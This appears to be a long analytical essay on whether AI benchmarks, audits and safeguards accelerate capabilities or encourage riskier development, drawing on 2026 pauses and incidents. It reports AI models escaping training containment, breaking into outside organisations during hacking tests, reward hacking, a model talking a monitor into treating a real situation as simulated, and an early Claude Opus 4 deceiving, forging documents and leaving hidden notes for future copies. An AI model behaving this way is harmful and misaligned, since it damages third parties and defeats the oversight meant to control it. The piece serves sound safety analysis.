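It is therefore hard to say how much SWE-bench contributed to progress. It probably helped developers compare versions of their agents, and it gave small groups tasks that would have been expensive to collect. But companies that wanted to sell programming agents would have needed a similar test anyway. To the extent that models memorised answers, their scores also overstate the progress that SWE-bench could have caused. SWE-bench was meant to improve agents from the start, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks that safety researchers design.

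### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI is closer to the safety community, but two episodes have made critics uneasy. In November 2024, it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept mostly secret so that models could not train on them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved an impressive score on the benchmark, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from the company.

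Even if OpenAI kept its promise, a private set of hard problems is useful to a developer. Suppose a company tries two training methods on copies of one model, and the copies solve 12% and 17% of the problems. The company can adopt the better method without training on any of the problems. Repeating this many times will improve the model, or at least its score on problems of this kind. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company used FrontierMath this way, or whether other mathematics problems would have worked just as well.

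In April 2025, Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It makes simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise tasks and be scored. Building one is much like building an agent benchmark, since both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to mark them. Mechanize is therefore a fairly direct example of people using measurement skills to improve models.

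It is less clear how much of this is due to Epoch. Able researchers who wanted to automate work could have learned these skills elsewhere, and AI companies already employed people to build training environments. We also can't infer much about the field from three founders without knowing how many other evaluators have moved into capabilities research and how many people have moved the other way.

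### Automated researchers that repair misaligned models

Developers usually repair the faults that an audit finds, but AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that try to remove a known fault from another model. The ten faults included deception, flattery, invented claims and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, receive a score and share the result with the others.

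A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on an honesty benchmark closed half of the 60-point gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Agents also could not use the benchmarks' data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

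The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human method each time. However, the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

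This is better evidence about training targets than a correlation, because Chen and colleagues set the targets themselves and observed the results. The improvement carried over to other benchmarks when the agents worked on several, but not when they worked on only one. If the same is true of capabilities, training on a single popular benchmark may mostly improve models' scores on that benchmark, while training on a varied collection could make them better in general. This is a cautious guess, since the main experiments used small models and measured alignment.

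Much of the procedure would transfer to capabilities research. Anthropic has published the code, and someone could replace the honesty benchmarks with programming tasks while leaving most of the system unchanged. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a concern similar to Wentworth's about slop, that automated alignment research could contain mistakes nobody notices. Chen and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way. Their first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the later title mentions only "well-characterized" failures.

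An earlier project may be even easier to reuse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Safety researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. But a good solution would also help a company train a better model when it has no expert answers to train it on.

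These methods may transfer less well to capabilities work. Half an hour of training on one chip is enough to change a small model's habits, but many improvements in capability may only show up in long, expensive runs. The agents also relied heavily on published methods. To reduce flattery, 98% of their proposals used a known approach, training the model on its own answers that didn't flatter. The published code, like published tests, probably matters more to smaller developers than to the leading companies.

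The effect on models' usefulness may matter more here. Customers dislike invented claims, and they can't safely give an agent access to their email if it obeys instructions hidden in messages. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. If such results hold up for faults beyond these ten, a company could prepare a model for sale faster and more cheaply. The experiment doesn't show that this would speed up the next model, which depends on whether alignment training was causing delays.

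### Why money is a poor measure of influence

The $25 million in benchmark grants was small compared with what AI companies spend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, at least four times as much. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, in which case the grants would equal less than 0.4% of that spending.

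But a benchmark can influence how companies spend these budgets. If a popular benchmark led a company to move 1% of $7 billion towards better agents, that would be $70 million, nearly three times the value of the grants. Several companies can use the same benchmark at no extra cost to the people who made it. However, the company would take the $70 million from other work, so agents may improve faster while something else improves more slowly. And a million-dollar grant for a benchmark that nobody uses has no effect on capabilities.

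Spending is also a poor guide to how much research gets done. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an automated researcher and $150 an hour for a human one. The same grant could therefore buy far more safety or capabilities experiments now than in 2023.

### Evidence that would establish a causal effect

An experiment could measure how much publishing tests improves models' skills. Suppose evaluators write tasks for 20 different skills, publish the tasks for ten skills chosen at random and keep the rest private. A year later, they test new models on fresh tasks for all 20, so that remembered answers don't raise the scores. If scores have risen from 20% to 60% on the published skills and from 20% to 50% on the others, publication has added about 10 points, and the other 30 would have come anyway.

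With only twenty skills, the experiment might miss a modest effect. It would also understate the effect if training on the published tasks improved the private skills too, and overstate it if developers neglected the private skills in favour of the published ones. Evaluators could check for both biases by including other skills that have little to do with the published tasks.

Developers could answer some questions more directly. They could train two copies of a model on the same amount of data, including tasks modelled on a safety benchmark for only one of them, and compare the two on unrelated tasks. For audits, they could record each fault that outsiders reported, whether their own engineers already knew about it, and how the model's general ability changed after the repair. They could also record when internal tests found the same fault independently, because finding a fault two weeks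 earlier through an audit would be much weaker evidence that audits speed up capabilities than finding it a year earlier.

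## Whether confidence in safeguards leads developers to train and use riskier models

A safeguard can change what a developer does with a model even if it doesn't make the model more capable. A company that trusts its monitors may run more AI agents, give them access to more of its systems, or start a training run it would otherwise have put off. People who worry about this effect expect the extra activity to cancel out some or all of the protection. Whether it does depends on how much the safeguard actually reduces risk and how much the company's behaviour changes.

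### How much extra use cancels a safeguard

Suppose each unit of use, say a thousand hours of work by AI agents, carries a small risk p of a serious accident, and a company uses x units. The total risk is then roughly R = p × x. A safeguard that halves p also halves R if use stays the same, and it still lowers R if use grows but less than doubles. If a safeguard cuts p by 90%, use would have to grow tenfold to bring R back to its original level.

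The company, however, acts on what it believes about the safeguard. Suppose it believes the safeguard removes 90% of the risk, so it raises use tenfold, expecting the total risk to stay constant. If the safeguard removes only 50%, the true risk is 0.5p × 10x, or five times the original. Had the company known the right figure, it would only have doubled its use, keeping the risk constant. The extra risk in this example therefore comes entirely from a mistaken belief, which a weak test could create and a good test could correct. In general, if the safeguard removes a share a of the risk and the company believes it removes a share b, holding the perceived risk constant multiplies the true risk by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

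An ordinary profit motive can lead a company to keep its risk constant even as its safeguards improve. Suppose a company earns a million dollars per unit of use but loses everything if there is an accident, and each unit adds p to the chance of an accident. If p is 1%, the expected earnings from x units are x(1 − 0.01x) million dollars, which peak at 50 units, where the chance of an accident is 50%. If a safeguard lowers p to 0.5%, expected earnings peak at 100 units, where the chance of an accident is again 50%. The company's expected earnings double from 25 to 50 million dollars, while the danger to everyone else stays the same. This result depends on earnings growing in proportion to use without limit. If the company runs out of chips or customers at 60 units, the safeguard reduces the risk to 30%.

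A safeguard can increase risk when a company follows a fixed rule. Suppose the company refuses any training run with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, and a planned run has an 8% chance. A safeguard that halves that chance to 4% leads the company to go ahead. The safeguard works as claimed, but the risk from this run has risen from zero to 4%. Wei Dai's argument about visible safety problems has the same structure, as do safety frameworks that permit a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough.

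*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams can make disaster more likely. Giving the teams more information about how capable they all are can do the same, so evaluators who publish such information could increase the risk. But the model assumes that teams trade safety directly for speed, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when somebody invents a better safeguard. Robert Trager and co-authors have studied models in which performance and safety are separate choices. In these models, when safety becomes easier to achieve, a company can make its systems safer, put the freed resources into performance, or do some of each.

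A safeguard that makes one company safer can still raise the combined risk if a rival increases its use to keep up. Suppose two companies each use 5 units at a risk of 1% per unit, for a combined risk of about 10%. One adopts a safeguard that halves its risk per unit and raises its use to 8 units, so its own risk falls from 5% to 4%. The other also raises its use to 8 units to keep up, but without the safeguard, so its risk rises to 8%. The combined risk is now about 12%, although the first company can truthfully advertise that it has become safer. If it had shared the safeguard, the combined risk would have been 8%.

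### Car safety rules, racing drivers and levees

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim about risk compensation. He concluded that American rules of the late 1960s, which required new cars to have seat belts and other protective features, had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. In his account, more accidents and more pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars.

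Later research has been more favorable to seat belts. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found more support for Peltzman in a 2007 study of professional stock-car racers, who drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

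AI companies' incentives to take risks are more like those of a racer, who may win prize money by speeding, than those of a commuter, who gains a couple of minutes. The companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and a lead of a few months can be valuable. They also have less reason than any driver to fear an accident, since much of the harm may fall on outsiders. But a driver can speed up without asking anyone, whereas a large training run requires months of planning, many chips and the approval of senior staff, which gives testers more chances to object.

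Levees, the banks that keep rivers out of towns, can make flood losses rarer but larger. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood-control works in the United States had encouraged people to build on flood plains, so that flood damage continued. Suppose a flood destroys ten riverside houses once every ten years, an average loss of one house a year. A levee that fails only once a century cuts the average to a tenth of a house a year. If people then build ninety more houses behind it, the average returns to one house a year, but all hundred houses are lost at once. Kulveit's dam works the same way. If the same thing happened with AI, it would matter a great deal, because societies that can recover from many small accidents might not recover from a single enormous one.

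These cases make partial compensation plausible, or stronger compensation where competition is fierce, but they don't show how large the effect would be in AI. Researchers could study seat belts because car accidents are common and states passed their laws at different times. The effect is harder to measure in AI because only a few companies train the most powerful models, and they change many things at once. These companies' use of AI also grows for reasons unrelated to safety, such as falling prices, so an increase in use after a new safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard caused it.

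### What the companies stopped, and when they started again

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work several times in 2026, so researchers can look for these effects in the companies. Several of the interruptions concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on practice tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
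| Anthropic | Changes to its practice tasks for reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Overhaul of the system and new checks on the tasks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July break-in | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
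| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | A monitor that watches for attempts to escape |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts by AI agents to escape, then repairs |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Progress on security and alignment |

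None of these pauses was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the summer pause. OpenAI said that when it restarted its largest run on 28 August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. At the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk tasks out of use until a person had reviewed them.

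The July incident exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

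OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. Leaving aside any change in confidence, a company on a fixed computing budget could therefore run about 17% less of that work, which is the opposite of risk compensation. OpenAI also says that the new security measures brought great cost and delays to its most advanced research.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training in February after a model showed signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. By spring, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. It therefore stopped all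 changes to the tasks for about a month. During that time it found problems in over 10% of the tasks, which it repaired before using them again.

Risk compensation does not explain this history well. In Peltzman's account, drivers speed up because they are wearing seat belts. Anthropic increased its training before its checks could handle the increase, and OpenAI gave models tools in unmonitored runs. Neither company seems to have waited for good safeguards before doing riskier things. A different kind of overconfidence may have contributed, since both companies evidently thought their existing protection was adequate.

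Anthropic also has some evidence that its checks reduced the risk of each training run. It deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring to succeed at its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic concludes that its work in the spring is a major reason why its public models are unlikely to behave this way. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because an ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of flawed tasks.

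### Restraint or permission

The sequence of pause, new safeguard and restart can be read favourably or unfavourably. The company may have been going to train the model in any case, so that safety staff made it wait until the work was less dangerous. Or it may have been worried enough to stop, and continued only because of the new safeguards. Public statements are consistent with both readings. OpenAI, for example, promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, which also implies that the work may go ahead once the safeguards are sufficient.

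The disagreement is about how likely a company would be to go ahead without a safeguard. In the earlier example, a training run carries an 8% risk, or 4% with a safeguard. If the company would certainly have gone ahead anyway, the safeguard reduced the risk from 8% to 4%. If it would certainly have cancelled the run, the safeguard raised the risk from zero to 4%. If the chances were even, the average risk without the safeguard was also 4%, so the safeguard made no difference. A safeguard that halves the danger therefore lowers the expected risk only if the company was more likely than not to go ahead without it. One that removes 90% of the danger lowers the expected risk if that chance was above 10%.

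Four kinds of evidence would help to separate the readings:

- The size and date of the run in the company's plans before the pause. If the run started late but at its original size, the company did not use the new safeguards as a reason to do more.
- Internal discussions of what to do if the safeguards failed their tests, including whether anyone seriously proposed cancelling the run.
- The conditions for restarting, with the date on which the company wrote them. A standard written after the safeguards were ready is easier to meet.
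- The behaviour of similar companies that had no such safeguards. If they kept training, cancellation was probably never likely.

Outsiders have little of this evidence, but there is some indirect evidence about whether the companies would have stayed stopped. Before July, both did work that they later judged too poorly protected. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It is therefore hard to believe that either company would have abandoned its next large model because it lacked a better monitor. The safeguards may well have brought the restart forward by weeks or months. Over a longer period, the favourable reading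 seems more likely, if the safeguards work about as well as the companies think.

A safety case is one way to make such decisions easier to judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and focuses on use inside the company. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

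A requirement to write a safety case before every large training run could restrain a company or just produce paperwork. Since the model has not been trained yet, the safety case has to rely on smaller models and on the safeguards around the run. Records of the cases that reviewers rejected or sent back would be the most informative evidence. If reviewers accepted twenty out of twenty at the first attempt, either the engineers were extremely careful or the review was a formality, and an outsider who saw only the final versions could not tell which.

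The November delay is the best candidate for restraint that no accident forced. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to put more staff on safety and had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety was another real sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay, though Amodei's essay contained much else.

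Six weeks is also short compared with how much faster the work has become. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, which it did not, a company working at double speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in the year as it did before. A delay of this length can give a company time to fix a particular problem, but it does not offset the faster pace of development.

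### The escape after the restart

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The model was apparently different from the one in the July incident, and there is no sign that the large run was at fault. But the escape casts doubt on OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards, because the company had just finished a major effort to prevent such escapes.

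OpenAI then paused training for 11 days and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open the possibility that an agent could find a more difficult route.

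Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a trial review had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

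In the model's terms, the escape and the reviews suggest that b was larger than a, meaning that the company overrated its protection. It is impossible to say by how much. The reviews are also evidence against the idea that evaluations mainly produce false confidence, because the testers gave OpenAI reasons to trust its safeguards less. A test creates false confidence when it misses a weakness or when the company hears only the reassuring results.

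### Models that stay inside the company

A company may keep using a model that it withholds from the public. The model that eventually drove the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI stated in a May 2026 governance framework that its risk processes covered models it had deployed externally, but covered models it used internally only "in some cases".

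*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar concern from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not deployed their internal safeguards. He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name any. He also doubted that published tests reflected how companies had actually used their models.

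Some people conclude that it would be better to release a dangerous model than to use it only within the company. A company that withholds its model avoids legal claims from customers, keeps its computing power for research and makes it harder for rivals to copy the model. It can also use the model to help build a successor out of public view. If the model were released and caused trouble, people would at least learn about the danger and might put pressure on the company.

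The argument is right that withholding a release may reduce risk less than it appears to, but its case for releasing the model is much weaker. A company that releases a model normally keeps using it internally, so release adds the risk from public use to the risk from internal use. If internal use carries a 3% risk and public use would add 2%, release raises the total to 5%. Release would reduce the total only if public alarm made the company cut the internal risk by more than two percentage points. That could happen, but people who recommend release for this reason are accepting a fairly certain harm in the hope of a reaction that may not come.

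A more direct remedy is to restrict internal use. According to UNN, Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one model and now waits 14 days before using a new model to help create later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is less than a quarter of his recommended minimum. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that he wants legally required risk assessments to cover models used inside the companies. Such rules would apply to research models that are never publicly released or given a system card.

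### The break-ins as warning shots

We can use the 2026 break-ins to partly test Kulveit's argument about warning shots by comparing what the companies knew beforehand with what they did once the incidents were public.

Developers had already reported some of the warning signs. In July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. During an internal test, the model published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's messaging system. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the relevant behaviour in its system cards. One model had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' passwords and other credentials.

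Neither company had predicted what followed. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the targets were real. In its audits, Anthropic had therefore found the right faults but underestimated how far a model would go.

Much of the response, including OpenAI's summer pause and wider monitoring, came only after the break-ins. Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations, introduced a monitor that can block a model's actions and set new rules for outside testers. OpenAI's public disclosure of its accident also led Anthropic to search for incidents and find ones it had missed, which is roughly what Kulveit would expect.

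OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off during the test, and it believes that the safeguards it was then using for its public products would have prevented the incident. Had they been on, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, and OpenAI might have treated a blocked attempt as routine. Quite possibly, there would have been no summer pause. This is the strongest evidence so far that a successful safeguard can keep developers from getting a useful warning.

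But the companies have also acted without a public accident. Anthropic's freeze in April began because its own staff had found faults, and it lasted about as long as the company's pauses after the incidents. In the same month, before it knew of any break-in, Anthropic began a security campaign, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and halting work on most new product features. These examples support Greenblatt's expectation that catching problems inside a company could prompt a useful response. They are weaker evidence about whether outsiders would respond, because an internal freeze does not alarm a public that hears about it months later.

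Damage outside a company does not guarantee a warning either. One of Anthropic's break-ins, a real attack on other people's systems, happened in January 2026, but the company identified it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Kulveit's argument depends on people noticing accidents, and in this case Anthropic had to search deliberately to find one.

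People can misread the cause of even a visible incident. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief and reckless about the possible harm. Mythos 5 worried the company most. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the record of the incident, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the situation was simulated, and it raised no alarm. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour reliably. Without the investigation, people might have concluded that the next test should be configured more carefully.

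### Break-ins caused by testing

The same incidents also count against testing, because they happened during security tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists such break-ins at four AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Gioino reports, a second company. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations, and at least one more in the incident that Anthropic found later. Google's Gemini broke into three companies and Meta's Muse into one. That makes about ten organisations, if none appears twice. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

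OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This number should not be added to the ten, because it may include the same victims and it covers activity outside tests, such as the escape on 20 September, which happened in training.

The victims had not agreed to take part in any evaluation. The developers also incurred costs. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face incident, not counting staff time and delays to research.

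Hacking evaluations are unusually likely to go wrong because testers remove the model's safeguards to learn what it can do, reward it for persistence, and repeat the test many times. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 runs found six in which the model attacked real systems, or one in 23,500. A test that seems safe to run once can therefore cause several break-ins if a company runs it often enough. The R = p × x calculation applies here too, with the testers' own runs counted as use.

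Defenders can fairly reply that most of the harm was avoidable. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It now asks outside testers to check this isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model exactly which systems it may touch, and monitor it throughout. These sensible rules seem so obvious that their earlier absence suggests the testers had been overconfident.

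The break-ins also gave developers information that their planned tests had not. But Anthropic later got similar information without attacking anyone, by recreating parts of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models' output, before they acted, correctly described the situation as simulated. Even so, running the simulation before the break-ins would have shown, without harming outsiders, that Mythos 5 would act much more harmfully than its system card suggested.

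## Whether test results change release decisions

Alfour claimed in early 2026 that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. This is partly a claim about evaluators' power and partly about the effect of their results. He is largely right about power, since outside evaluators can't order a company to withhold a model. But a company can still act on a result that it was free to ignore. Alfour's claim also covers only outside evaluations, so a company that cancels a release because of its own tests doesn't contradict it, though such a case does bear on whether testing reduces risk.

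### How to tell whether a test made the difference

When a company postpones a model and cites safety, an outsider who wants to check that explanation needs to know who found the problem and when, what the company then changed, and whether it had another reason to make the same change. The date matters because a result that arrives after a decision can't have caused it. Other reasons for a delay might be that the model is expensive to run, that no rival has anything better, or that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is flattering publicity.

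Companies can respond to a bad result by withdrawing a version so that customers never get it, delaying it, giving it only to selected users, or releasing it to everybody with safeguards that block some requests. Withdrawal isn't always the most expensive option, because a company may lose less by dropping a version it can replace in a month than by running a safeguard that irritates scientists for years.

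The main cases since 2025 look like this:

| Model | Who raised the problem | What the company changed | What happened afterwards | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version (spring 2025) | Apollo and Anthropic | Corrected the model | Anthropic released a later version in May | Customers would have disliked the fault |
| Claude Opus 4, final version (May 2025) | Anthropic | Added safeguards | Anthropic kept them for later models | A reputation for caution |
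| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI, then two government institutes | Added safeguards, then repaired them | OpenAI kept the product available | Some of the flaws also endangered customers |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | Restricted access | The public got a model of this class in June | Publicity, the cost of running it |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Added safeguards, restricted hacking features | A successor at the same danger level followed in November | Fear of lawsuits or regulation |
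| A Meta Muse model (by September 2026) | Unclear | Delay | Unclear | Pressure on the whole industry |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Withdrawal | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Faults that were also bad for business, political timing |
| Some of Anthropic's newest models (November 2026) | Anthropic | Delay of general release | Still on hold when Anthropic announced it | A recent stock-market listing |

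Outsiders appear in only two rows, and in both of them the company had also found a danger itself.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The case that comes closest to refuting Alfour happened before he wrote. In spring 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested the model in contrived situations where deception would help it reach a goal, and it deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write programs that spread by themselves, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing this version or using it internally. Anthropic published the advice in Claude Opus 4's system card that May.

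Anthropic did not release that version. It blamed much of the behaviour on the model's tendency to follow almost any instruction in its system prompt (the instructions a business uses to set up a model for its own purposes), and wrote that it had mitigated the problem in later versions. The outside testers' objection came before the correction, as we would expect if their test changed the release.

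But the system card also reports that Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour in similar early versions. They would probably have corrected it without Apollo, if only because few businesses want a model that obeys every harmful instruction. A mid-training version is not usually a candidate for release. Apollo may have made the correction more urgent or more thorough, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. Apollo's advice also concerned only the early version, so it is not evidence that the correction was good enough.

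Anthropic's own tests led to a clearer change. When it released Opus 4 on 22 May, it applied stricter precautions than it had used for any earlier model, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for these precautions, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

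Publicity could explain part of this decision, since Anthropic attracts customers and staff by being known as careful. It doesn't explain very well why the company kept the precautions for later models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then the precautions were no longer news, but the classifiers still used computing power and sometimes blocked innocent questions from biologists.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had revised the policy that set the precautions. Ryan Greenblatt complained that the company had quietly weakened its security requirement, which no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He appreciated the new protections but objected to weakening the requirement at the last minute. If he was right, Anthropic complied with its policy partly by changing it. This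 is hard to notice from a system card alone, because the card compares a model with the policy in force on the day of release.

### ChatGPT agent and the institutes' reports

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI chose that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. The company added monitors that check conversations about biology and can block an answer.

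The UK institute and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, later found weaknesses in OpenAI's protections, as OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways round its biological safeguards. OpenAI responded by altering its software, retraining classifiers or changing how it enforced its rules. CAISI found two flaws that might have let an attacker take control of the computer an agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

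These are the best documented cases of outside testing leading to changes. The institutes found specific faults, which OpenAI fixed after learning of them. OpenAI would presumably have found some of them itself later, and it would have wanted to fix the two security flaws anyway because they endangered its customers. It had less commercial reason to strengthen the biological safeguards, which protect people who may never use ChatGPT.

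Whether this refutes Alfour depends on what he meant by constraining a model. If making a classifier block more requests counts, outside testers have constrained models several times. They are not publicly known to have kept a finished product off the market against its developer's wishes. The repairs fall far short of what Alfour wants, but a repaired safeguard can still stop someone from getting help with a virus.

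OpenAI's new precautions came eight weeks after Anthropic's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" that might connect the two, in which companies copy each other's good practices so as not to lose staff or customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it works without central direction.

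If Amodei is right, one test result can change releases at several companies. But OpenAI warned in February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. Companies whose models improve at a similar rate will reach similar thresholds at about the same time, and may then take similar precautions without copying each other.

### Four months of waiting for Mythos

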